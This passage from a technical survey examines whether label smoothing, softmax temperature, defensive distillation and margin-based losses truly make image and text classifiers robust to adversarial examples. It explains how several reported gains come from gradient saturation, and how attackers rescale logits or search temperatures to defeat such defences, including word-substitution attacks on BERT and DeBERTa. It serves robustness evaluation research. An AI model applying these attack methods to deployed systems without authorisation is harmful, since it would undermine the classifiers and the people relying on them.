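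Theory has not established whether label smoothing improves adversarial robustness either. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) relates smoothing to methods that keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input. In one experiment, networks trained with smoothing retained less information about irrelevant digits pasted over CIFAR-10 photographs. Similar methods have improved adversarial robustness, but Kudo cites earlier work in which smoothing reduced it, and does not resolve the discrepancy.

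Results on text are more favourable. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports that smoothing significantly improved the robustness of pretrained language models such as BERT against several popular attacks, and that the models made fewer overconfident errors on adversarial examples. Attacks on text usually replace words or characters, so the failures of small gradient steps on images don't carry over directly. But many text attacks use the model's output scores to choose which word to change, and smoothing flattens those scores. A convincing test would therefore include substitutions found on a model trained on hard labels, since these don't depend on the smoothed model's scores.

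## Softmax temperature in training and at test time

Temperature is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax. It changes the scale of the logits, whereas label smoothing limits the logit margin by changing the targets. A developer can train a network with a temperature or fit one after training to correct the network's confidences. An attacker can also choose a temperature for a private copy of the network to make adversarial examples easier to find. A temperature fitted after training cannot change any prediction. A training temperature can affect the final decision boundary, but only by altering the course of training. The largest robustness gains credited to it seem to come from attacks that failed to find existing adversarial examples.

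### Fitting a temperature after training

Guo and colleagues recalibrate a trained network by temperature scaling. They keep the weights fixed and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. Suppose a two-class network gives its predicted class a logit margin of 5 on every input, so its confidence is always 0.993, but only 90% of its predictions are correct. The cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence is 0.9, which requires 5/T = ln 9, so T is 2.28.

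Changing the softmax temperature at test time rescales the logits, so it doesn't move the decision boundaries. It can still change the robust accuracy measured by an attack, but only by affecting the attack itself, since many attacks use the probabilities or their gradients.

### Absorbing a training temperature into the last layer

A network trained at temperature T minimises the cross-entropy of softmax(z/T). In most networks the logits are z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the penultimate layer. Dividing them by T gives (W/T)h + b/T, the logits of a network with last-layer weights W/T and biases b/T at temperature 1. A network can therefore represent the same decision boundaries at any temperature, provided its last-layer weights and biases can be scaled freely. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant do not meet this condition.

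The temperature does affect how training gets there. Let U = W/T. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is 1/T times its gradient with respect to U. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes W by η/T times the gradient for U, and changes U itself by η/T² times that gradient. The gradients of the earlier layers depend on W and T only through U (the biases work the same way), so those layers keep the learning rate η. Training by gradient descent at temperature T is thus equivalent to training at temperature 1 with these changes to the last layer:

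- Its initial weights and biases are T times smaller.
- Its learning rate is T² times smaller.
- Any weight-decay penalty on it is T² times as strong, because ‖W‖² = T²‖U‖².

At T = 50 with a learning rate of 0.1, the last layer starts 50 times smaller and learns at a rate of 0.00004. Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, which cancels one factor of T, so under Adam the last layer's rate falls by a factor of 50 instead of 2,500. Some implementations compensate for the smaller gradients by multiplying the loss by T, as *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) does.

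### Effects on the course of training

In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) derive the same factor of T² for early training, while the network still behaves like a linear function of its weights. During this phase, networks that start with the same z/T follow the same learning curve at every temperature, provided the learning rates are scaled by T². At a high temperature, a network has to change its raw logits more to change z/T by a given amount, so its weights move further and it leaves the linear phase before it has learned much. At a low temperature, a network can stay close to the linear approximation throughout training.

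In experiments on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for wide residual networks without batch normalisation rose in proportion to the temperature. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of about 100, and above that some training runs failed. With batch normalisation, the best temperature was about 0.1, so the best value depends heavily on the architecture. On ImageNet, a temperature of about 3.3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.51% to 77.37%, compared with 77.17% for label smoothing. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) reports that practitioners usually leave the training temperature at 1 or search for a good value, and proposes a formula instead.

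These experiments measured accuracy, not robustness, but they also show how temperature affects confidence. At the end of training, the scaled logits z/T were about the same size at almost every setting, so the networks were about equally confident at their own training temperatures, and their raw logits must have grown roughly in proportion to T. If the developer removes the temperature at test time, the probabilities become far more extreme. For example, a scaled margin of 5 at a training temperature of 50 is a raw margin of 250, so removing the temperature reduces the other class's probability from 0.007 to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

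With weight decay, the temperature also affects which boundary minimises the objective. Agarwala and colleagues analyse a network in its linear phase with a penalty on how far the weights move. When the penalty keeps z/T small, the solution is the same as after one gradient step from initialisation, where every example counts about equally. When z/T is large, a few examples can dominate. Raising T without weakening the penalty therefore shifts training towards weighting examples equally.

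A small example shows that this shift can help or harm robustness. Suppose one class contains (1, 0) and (1, 6), the other contains (−1, 0) and (−1, −6), and a linear classifier without a bias trains to its optimum with a fixed weight-decay penalty. At very low temperatures, its weights approach the maximum-margin direction (1, 0), and every point lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. At very high temperatures, they approach the direction of the signed sum of the points, (1, 3), and the distance is 6.0 for (1, 6) but 0.32 for (1, 0). An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 or 2 can change half of the predictions at the high temperature. At the low temperature, the attacker can change none of them with a budget of 0.5 but all of them with a budget of 2.

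### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early defence that relied on a high training temperature. Distillation originally meant training a small network on the output probabilities of a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

1. Train a network on hard labels at a high temperature T.
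2. Compute its probabilities for the training examples at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network at temperature T with these probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

One argument for the defence was that soft labels show which classes resemble each other. An image of a digit might get a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, and learning both should keep the network from fitting the hard labels too tightly. The other argument was that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. With two classes and a raw logit margin M, the gradient of the probability is

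∇p = (1/T) p(1 − p) ∇M

For fixed logits, this shrinks as T grows, but training changes the logits. If M and its slope grow in proportion to T, the factor 1/T cancels. Returning to temperature 1 then pushes p(1 − p) almost to zero, so the probabilities barely change near the data even if the boundary has not moved. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that ideal training on the soft labels would reproduce the first network. They attribute the second network's better behaviour to imperfect optimisation and limited data.

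In early tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, the success rate of an attack that changes a small number of pixels fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a small change to the pixel attack defeated defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner trained a distilled network on MNIST at T = 100 and found that the L1 norm of its logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The pixel attack selects pixels that raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of the others. In that sum, a class with a logit of −100 counts as much as the leading class, although it has no chance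 of being predicted. Larger logits make this flaw worse. Attacking the softmax probabilities would avoid the flaw, but the gradients of those probabilities vanish on the distilled network.

Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T inside the attack, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. The new attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of images to a chosen wrong class, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

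In Carlini and Wagner's longer paper on evaluating robustness, their minimum-distance attacks succeeded every time against distilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation in their average-case test, where they targeted a chosen wrong class.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
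| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation adds almost nothing, but the CIFAR-10 distances rose by about 80%. Either distillation changed training in a way that moved the boundary somewhat, or the attack missed the smallest perturbation by more on the distilled network. We can't tell which from these distances, since they are only upper bounds. Even the increased distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

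Dividing the logits by T also restores the gradients for the fast gradient sign method, but that attack still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence, for example with adversarial examples transferred from another network, and proposes a variant.

### Training at a high temperature without distillation

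In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) varied only the training temperature, without using soft labels. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch and attacked them at temperature 1 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD and their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

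| Training temperature | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The pattern was similar on harder datasets. Raising the temperature from 1 to 50 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to 72.92% on CIFAR-100 and to 54.95% on Tiny-ImageNet. With a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was already 89.07% at a temperature of 10.

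At T = 50, the PGD and Carlini-Wagner results differ by 57 points, which shows that most of the robustness measured with PGD is not real. The Carlini-Wagner figures are not good evidence of a gain either. At T = 1, where the network is undefended, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed 19.19% of the images, although PGD found an adversarial example for every one. A higher score against Carlini-Wagner on another network may only mean that the attack missed more images.

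Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the direction and size of the attack's gradient. They found that at higher training temperatures, an image's features were more nearly equidistant from all the wrong classes. An untargeted cross-entropy attack normally concentrates on the most likely wrong class, but in this case no wrong class stands out. They concede that the robustness does not hold against targeted attacks, and they count DLR and FAB as targeted because each step is directed at one wrong class.

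### Direction or saturation

Xuan and colleagues also argue that attacking at temperature 1 avoids weakening the gradients. But if the raw logits grow with the training temperature, attacking at temperature 1 saturates the softmax and weakens the gradients. Saturation could then explain most of the PGD result. This is an inference, because they report neither gradient sizes nor attacks on rescaled logits, but it fits their measurements well.

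Suppose a typical image has a margin of 5 at the training temperature. Its raw margin would be 50 at T = 10 and 150 at T = 30. In single precision, the whole cross-entropy gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 88 to 104, depending on the hardware. PGD should therefore still work at T = 10 and fail at T = 30. Accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between those temperatures, while accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rises by less than 4 points. A gradual evening-out of the distances to wrong classes would not obviously produce such a sudden jump under PGD.

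Accuracy under PGD at T = 100 is also within a point of clean accuracy, which is consistent with the attack hardly moving the images. Plots of the logits support this, since the logits before and after PGD were nearly identical at high training temperatures. If the attack had moved the images but in a poor direction, the logits would probably have changed more.

The success of targeted attacks is also consistent with saturation. A targeted cross-entropy attack lowers −log p_t for a chosen wrong class t. When the correct class y has a probability of almost 1, the gradient of this loss is approximately ∇(z_y − z_t), which does not vanish. High confidence can therefore make an untargeted cross-entropy attack fail while a targeted one still has full-sized gradients.

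Repeating untargeted PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would test whether saturation is the whole cause. If it is, accuracy under attack should fall to about its level at T = 1. Any remaining advantage could come from the wrong classes having nearly equal logits, which also made PGD less effective on networks trained with smoothed labels, or from the decision boundary having actually moved. Targeted attacks would then distinguish between those two causes.

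Another weakness is that the ResNet-50 networks were all trained with a learning rate of 0.1, even though a higher temperature reduces the last layer's effective rate. Accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, rose from 72.53% at T = 1 to 74.44% at T = 50. This gain is probably real, since measuring it doesn't require gradients from the network, but it could be due to a better step size.

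### Sharpened outputs and attacks on text

Temperature can also disrupt attacks that don't use the network's gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how Raina, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They attacked the classifier with PWWS, which replaces words in an order that depends on how strongly each word affects the output probabilities.

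Dividing the trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1 raised its accuracy under PWWS from 20.42% to 59.29%, and under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, from 20.11% to 65.60%. Neither increase can be a real gain in robustness, because the rescaled model predicts the same class as the original for every text.

Sharpening substantially changed the order in which the attack tries words. For PWWS, the rank correlation between the original and sharpened models' word orders averaged only 0.28. Rounding is a likely cause. With two classes, the probability always rises with the logit margin, so in exact arithmetic, ranking words by how much their removal lowers the probability would give the same order at any temperature. Once most of the probabilities round to 1, many words appear to have no effect.

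A developer can make a model more confident by accident. Raina and colleagues found that gradient normalisation, which rescales every training gradient to the same length, raised the model's mean confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose to 53.03% without adversarial training. Adding normalisation to a form of adversarial training that perturbs word embeddings raised accuracy under the attack from 26.70% to 64.45%.

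### How the attacker finds a temperature

Raina and colleagues propose two ways to undo the effect. The one that needs less computation is ordinary temperature scaling. The attacker fits T to minimise the cross-entropy on a labelled validation set, attacks a copy of the model with its logits divided by T, and tests the resulting texts on the original model. The original misclassifies every text that the copy misclassifies.

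The alternative is to search directly for the temperature at which an attack lowers accuracy the most. When DeepWordBug was run on the validation set at different temperatures, accuracy under attack was almost a convex function of T, high at both extremes and low in between. A standard one-dimensional search (the Brent-Dekker method) can therefore find the minimum without gradients. The table gives accuracy under PWWS before and after each correction.

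| Model | Mean confidence | No correction | Calibrated | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 20.42% | 20.46% | not reported |
| Sharpened | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Flattened | 50.00% | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| Trained with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% | not reported |

Calibration removed all of the false gain from the sharpened model but failed on the flattened one, whose logits had been divided by a very large number. The flattened model's mean confidence was still 50.00% after fitting, so the fit had barely changed its probabilities. Evaluators who recalibrate should therefore check that the confidences have moved into a usable range.

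Direct search is more reliable than calibration but slower, and its many similar queries could alert the operator of a public service. Calibration needs only predictions on ordinary texts. Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than a single temperature, was unstable. On the sharpened model it left 37.46% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 19.70 points.

Transferred examples were a weaker check. A model trained with Danskin's Descent Direction, a form of adversarial training that includes gradient normalisation, kept 50.00% accuracy on PWWS texts made on the original model. Its accuracy fell to 23.08% when it was recalibrated before the attack. An attacker who can read the logits could avoid choosing a temperature by ranking words by their effect on the logit margin.

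### The claimed gain at temperature 200

Raina and colleagues also claim that training at a high temperature really improves robustness. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at T = 200 and recalibrated it before each attack. Its accuracy under PWWS was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for a model trained at T = 1 and recalibrated in the same way. Accuracy also rose under two other word-substitution attacks, from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 32.40% to 35.83% under BAE. Under DeepWordBug it rose from 21.11% to 35.18%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Both models used gradient normalisation, which prevented a larger loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures.

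The PWWS result is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was 10 points, with a standard error of about 2, based on standard deviations of 3.07 and 1.22 points over three seeds. This gain is also more credible than the PGD figures of Xuan and colleagues, because recalibration removes the false gain that sharpening produces.

Raina and colleagues' explanation for the gain is weaker. They suggest that a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, so an attacker has to change them more. But larger logits alone do not make an attack harder, so if the gain is real, the ratio of margin to slope must have increased.

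A possible cause is that high temperatures weight the training examples more evenly. At T = 1, a review with a raw margin of 20 has a weight (1 − p_y) of 2×10⁻⁹ in the gradient, and a misclassified review with a margin of −20 has a weight of almost 1. At T = 200, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525. Training at high temperatures therefore keeps widening the margins of reviews that the model already classifies correctly, which may lead the model to rely on more of the words in each review. Xuan and colleagues also observe that high temperatures even out the weights, but no experiment has linked this to robustness on text.

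Results on other datasets are mixed. The table shows accuracy under PWWS after recalibration.

| Dataset | T = 1 | T = 10 or 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 21.36% | 24.71% | 26.36% |
| Emotion (tweets) | 11.85% | 12.68% | 14.43% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 10.23% | 11.98% | 11.89% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 19.79% | 17.38% | 22.00% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 28.63% | 32.75% | 26.08% |
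| AGNews (news topics) | 43.00% | 37.58% | not reported |

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. On AGNews, higher temperatures reduced robustness. But when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of its articles, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 42.08% to 50.42%. They have no explanation for the reversal. Any benefit seems to depend on the dataset and the amount of training data.

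The main doubt about the T = 200 result is whether the recalibration was adequate. Raina and colleagues checked the result by calibration rather than direct search, fitting the temperature by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. If 12% of validation reviews were misclassified and every raw margin were 200 in size, the best temperature would be about 100, but plain gradient descent starting from 1 would reach only about 15 in 5,000 steps. The confidences would still be above 0.99999, and the attack might still have poor information. The actual logits may have been much smaller, and the fit would then have been adequate.

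The T = 200 model also correctly classified 47.53% of the PWWS texts generated against the T = 1 model. This adds little support, because direct attacks had already reduced the T = 200 model's accuracy to 31.49%.

The most useful next tests would be a direct search for the attack temperature on the T = 200 model and an attack that ranks words by the logit margin. If accuracy stays near 31%, a false gain from sharpening is no longer a plausible explanation. The T = 1 model should also get its own learning-rate search, since temperature changes the effective step size. The comparison should include T = 1 models that lose a point of clean accuracy in some other way. The researchers would also need to choose the temperature on validation data and repeat the test with new seeds on several datasets, including the full AGNews set, where the method has so far made the model less robust.

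## Losses that aim at a larger margin

Some losses reward a wide margin directly. Most of them measure the margin at the logits or at the features, and either kind can grow without the decision boundary moving away from the data. In published tests on image classifiers, training with these losses alone gave almost no robustness against strong attacks. Losses that widen the input margin have done better against such attacks, but they require finding points on the decision boundary throughout training, which makes them forms of adversarial training.

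### Meeting a logit target by scaling

A classifier can meet a target for the logit margin just by scaling up its logits. In the two-class example, multiplying the weights by 10 raises the logit margin at (1, 0.5) from 5 to 50 but leaves the L2 distance to the boundary at 1. Elsayed and colleagues explain that a support vector machine avoids this problem because it minimises the slope for a fixed logit margin. Deep networks have no equally simple expression for the slope.

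A hinge loss sets a target τ for the logit margin M and equals max(0, τ − M), so it stops acting once the margin reaches the target. Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019), in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, minimise a similar sum without the cut-off at zero:

Σ λ_x (τ − M(x)), summed over the training examples x

All weights λ_x start at 1. If some examples miss the target after training, the procedure raises their weights and trains again. A ResNet-18 met targets of 50 and 150 on every CIFAR-10 training image in the first round, so no reweighting was necessary.

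The wide logit margins did not make the network robust. On images made by a one-step attack of strength 0.1 against a cross-entropy network, accuracy was 6.0% for a network trained with cross-entropy and 10.1% for both margin-trained networks, about the 10% that giving every image the same label would score. Tripling the target did not change the 10.1% figure, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack was about three times as strong as the usual 8/255, so the margins could still have helped against weaker attacks.

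### Additive and angular margins

Another approach keeps cross-entropy but handicaps the correct class during training. One version, which Kesidis and colleagues describe, adds a constant m to every wrong logit:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j + m − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes

This is the ordinary loss with every logit gap reduced by m. The network can compensate by scaling up its logits.

Face recognition systems prevent this by normalising both the feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1. The logit of class k is then s·cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors and s is a scale factor. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives the correct class's logit in the two best-known losses:

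- CosFace: s·(cos θ_y − m)
- ArcFace: s·cos(θ_y + m)

The wrong classes keep their usual logits, and all the logits then go into ordinary cross-entropy. With s fixed, lengthening the features or the last layer's weights no longer changes the loss, so training can lower it only by changing the angles between them.

Suppose the weight vectors of two classes are 90 degrees apart, and the feature vector lies between them. The boundary is at 45 degrees. With m = 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), ArcFace gives the correct class the larger logit only if the feature vector is within 31 degrees of that class's weight vector, and so at least 14 degrees from the boundary. But the loss doesn't limit how far a small change to the image can turn the feature vector. If changing each pixel by 1/255 can turn it by 15 degrees, an attacker can still push a feature vector that is 14 degrees from the boundary across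 it.

The developers of these losses had a different goal, which was to help face recognition systems tell apart people who were not in the training data. This is easier if the images of each person form a compact cluster. More recently, *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) builds a margin into a different family of losses, and *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses ArcFace to separate identities.

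*ExpFace* (Zheng, 2025) penalises examples near the middle of their class more than those at its edge, where noisy examples tend to lie. This may suit noisy data, but it gives a smaller penalty to the examples that are probably easiest to attack. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) uses ArcFace to train auxiliary networks that detect adversarial examples, which leaves the original classifier's boundary unchanged.

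### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, made a direct claim of robustness for a feature margin. They argue that the softmax lets the features spread out without limit, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss omits the softmax and pulls the feature vector h(x) towards a fixed centre for its class:

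L = ½ ‖h(x) − c_y‖²

The centres all have length 10 in the main experiments, and an algorithm places them as far apart in angle as possible before training. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. With ten classes, any two centres are 14.9 apart, so a feature vector at its class's centre is about 7.5 from the nearest boundary in feature space.

Pang and colleagues expect dense clusters around the centres to help because robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and a dense cluster gives each example many close neighbours. But a dense cluster of training images does not limit how far a perturbation can move one image's features, and moving them by 7.5 towards another centre changes the prediction.

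They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 and adapted PGD to the new loss. Untargeted attacks increased the distance to the correct centre, and targeted attacks reduced the distance to the centre of one wrong class. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | MMC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Targeted PGD, 10 steps | at most 1% | 48.7% |
| Untargeted PGD, 10 steps | 3.7% | 36.0% |
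| Targeted PGD, 50 steps | at most 1% | 26.6% |
| Untargeted PGD, 50 steps | 3.6% | 24.8% |

Accuracy barely changed with 100 or 200 steps. Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA to check for gradient masking. Using more samples to improve its gradient estimates lowered accuracy under the untargeted version from 57% to 37%, close to the PGD results. They take this as evidence that the robustness is real, but agreement between two attacks that follow the same loss shows only that the gradients are usable, not that following the loss leads to the nearest boundary. The untargeted attack can miss that boundary because a feature vector can move away from its own centre without getting closer to any other. For example, the prediction never changes if the vector moves straight outwards from the origin.

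*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports a much stronger attack. The MMC network's largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, which roughly matches the negative squared distances between the centres. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under a cross-entropy attack from 24% to 18%, so saturation explained only a small part of the apparent robustness. Minimising the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn then lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

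This is essentially the targeted loss that Pang and colleagues used, but aimed at every class. The extra targets could account for much of the difference. If nine targeted attacks each failed on 26.6% of the images, and their failures were independent, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000.

Earlier losses of this kind did even worse. The centre loss also pulls features towards class centres, but it learns the centres during training and needs cross-entropy to keep them apart. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (2018) reports that combining the two losses made networks substantially more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But Pang and colleagues measured 4.3% accuracy for the combination under 50-step untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy alone.

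MMC may still be useful when combined with adversarial training. When the training images came from targeted PGD attacks, replacing cross-entropy with MMC raised accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD from 47.8% to 53.5% at 8/255, and from 16.0% to 45.1% at 16/255. The second gain is suspiciously large, since the MMC network lost only 8 points when the perturbation budget doubled. When the training attacks were untargeted, the gains were 1.1 points at 8/255 and 6.2 points at 16/255. Testing with an attack on every class centre would show how much of these gains is real.

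### The linearised input margin

Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order estimate of the input margin into the loss:

L = max(0, γ + max over j of (z_j − z_y) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖_q)

For a correctly classified image, the loss is the amount by which the estimated distance to the boundary falls short of a target γ. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the estimated distance. The same formula can set a margin at a hidden layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's outputs. Training also includes a small cross-entropy term and takes about 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

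To save computation, each weight update treats the denominator (the slope) as a constant, and the next step recomputes it. The margin term therefore trains the network to widen the logit gap but not directly to reduce the slope. Scaling up the logits appears to increase the margin within a step, but the gain disappears when the slope is recomputed. On MNIST, using the full gradient made little difference to accuracy.

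Even with the full gradient, a network could satisfy this loss by flattening its outputs around the training images. In the hyperbolic tangent example, the loss would be zero for any target up to about 1,100, although the true distance is only 1.

The published tests cannot rule this out. Elsayed and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, both directly on the margin-trained networks and by transferring images made on a cross-entropy network. At a budget of 0.1, the best margin-trained network on MNIST classified 90% of the transferred images correctly, compared with 67% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the gain against transferred images was about 14 points. On ImageNet, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 33% to 44%. That attack is weak, since even an ordinary ImageNet network keeps 33% accuracy against it at three times the usual budget.

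### How a weight update moves the boundary

The effect of training on the input margin depends on what happens at the boundary. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an image x, so that the logit margin M(x̂) is zero. If a small weight update raises M(x̂), x̂ is now on the correct side and the boundary has moved away from x. It moves further if M changes slowly with the input there, because the input then has to change more to bring M back to zero. Xu and colleagues derive the resulting speed, the rate at which the input margin grows:

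speed = ∇_θ M(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x M(x̂)‖_q

Here θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights, and q gives the dual of the attacker's norm, as before. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image.

For the linear example, the nearest boundary point to (1, 0.5) in L2 is (0.4, −0.3). Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) changes the score at that boundary point by 0.3(0.4) + 0.4(−0.3) = 0, and the boundary stays in place. Rescaling the weights therefore does not lower a loss that acts at the boundary point. Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9) instead raises the score there by 0.07. Dividing this by the slope of 5 gives a predicted increase in distance of 0.014, which matches the true increase to three decimal places.

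Ding and colleagues had already proved the part of this result needed for training. They write δ* for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction at x, which they call the shortest successful perturbation. If the loss is smooth, the gradient that lowers it at x + δ* is the same, up to a scalar factor, as the gradient that raises the input margin. A separate result covers ReLU networks. Training can therefore widen the input margin by lowering an ordinary classification loss at x + δ*.

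Training can't locate that point from gradients at the clean image, so it has to search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. This search is an adversarial attack, and maximising the input margin this way is adversarial training with a separate perturbation budget for each image.

### MMA training

Ding and colleagues call their method Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. It repeats these steps for each batch of training images:

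1. Separate the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.
2. Run PGD on each correctly classified image, using the perturbation length found the last time the image came up.
3. Search along the direction PGD found for the point where the loss crosses zero. If PGD failed to change the prediction, search further out, and if it succeeded, search closer in.
4. Save the new length, and keep the perturbed image for training if the length is below a limit, d_max.
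5. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the misclassified images at full weight, the clean correctly classified images at weight 1/3, and the perturbed images at weight 2/3.

The search for the perturbed image uses a smoothed logit margin that is zero when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1/2. The perturbed image therefore has a weight of about 1/2 in the gradient, however confident the network is on the clean image.

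Step 5 includes clean images to fix a problem with training only on boundary points and misclassified images. When Ding and colleagues trained that way, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding δ*.

The theory behind MMA training also explains a weakness of adversarial training with a fixed budget ε. If ε equals an image's input margin, lowering the logit-margin loss at the worst point within the budget increases that margin. If ε is smaller than the margin, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, lowering the loss raises only an upper bound, and the decision boundary may move closer to the image. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images had margins below 0.05 after training at a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a limit of 3.0.

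In the L-infinity norm, training with a fixed perturbation budget of 24/255 failed, reaching only 10.9% clean accuracy. Increasing the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs gave 58.4%, as the theory would suggest.

Ding and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD runs and with PGD images made on 31 other networks. MMA training with d_max at 32/255 gave 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 46.5% for adversarial training at a fixed 8/255. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 18.9% for MMA training and 12.3% for adversarial training.

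This advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, an MMA-trained network had 39.76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Xu and colleagues trained their own and measured 44.02%, about 9 points below their adversarially trained network. For comparison, ten adversarially trained networks had between 44.28% and 59.54% accuracy under Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack. MMA training does produce robustness, since a hard-label network scores about zero under such attacks, but less than its original tests suggested. The flat loss surface that hampered PGD during training may also have hampered it in those tests.

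### Boundary movement during adversarial training

Xu and colleagues used the speed formula to examine single steps of adversarial training. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with no robust accuracy and one with 42%, and trained each on one batch at 8/255. In the first network, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images in that batch with input margins below 8/255. In the second, the figure was 29.4%. The network uses the same weights for every image, so an update that helps most images can still reduce the margins of others.

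Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a cost for each input margin R to the cross-entropy on clean images:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold r_0, and 0 otherwise

The margin loss falls more steeply at small margins, so widening those reduces it more. DyART finds the boundary points with 20 steps of a modified FAB attack. To avoid a separate calculation for each class, it uses a smoothed boundary that always lies at least as close to the image as the true one. Training starts with ten epochs on clean images because the margin loss applies only to images the network already classifies correctly.

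Among images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART cut the share with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% on the first of the two networks. This may be due more to DyART dividing each image's gradient by the slope at the boundary, which MMA training does not do, than to the shape of its cost function. On CIFAR-10, α is 3 and r_0 is 16/255. If R is in the same units as r_0, the weight exp(−αR) falls only from 1 to 0.83 as R goes from 0 to r_0, which is a weak preference for small margins.

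The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
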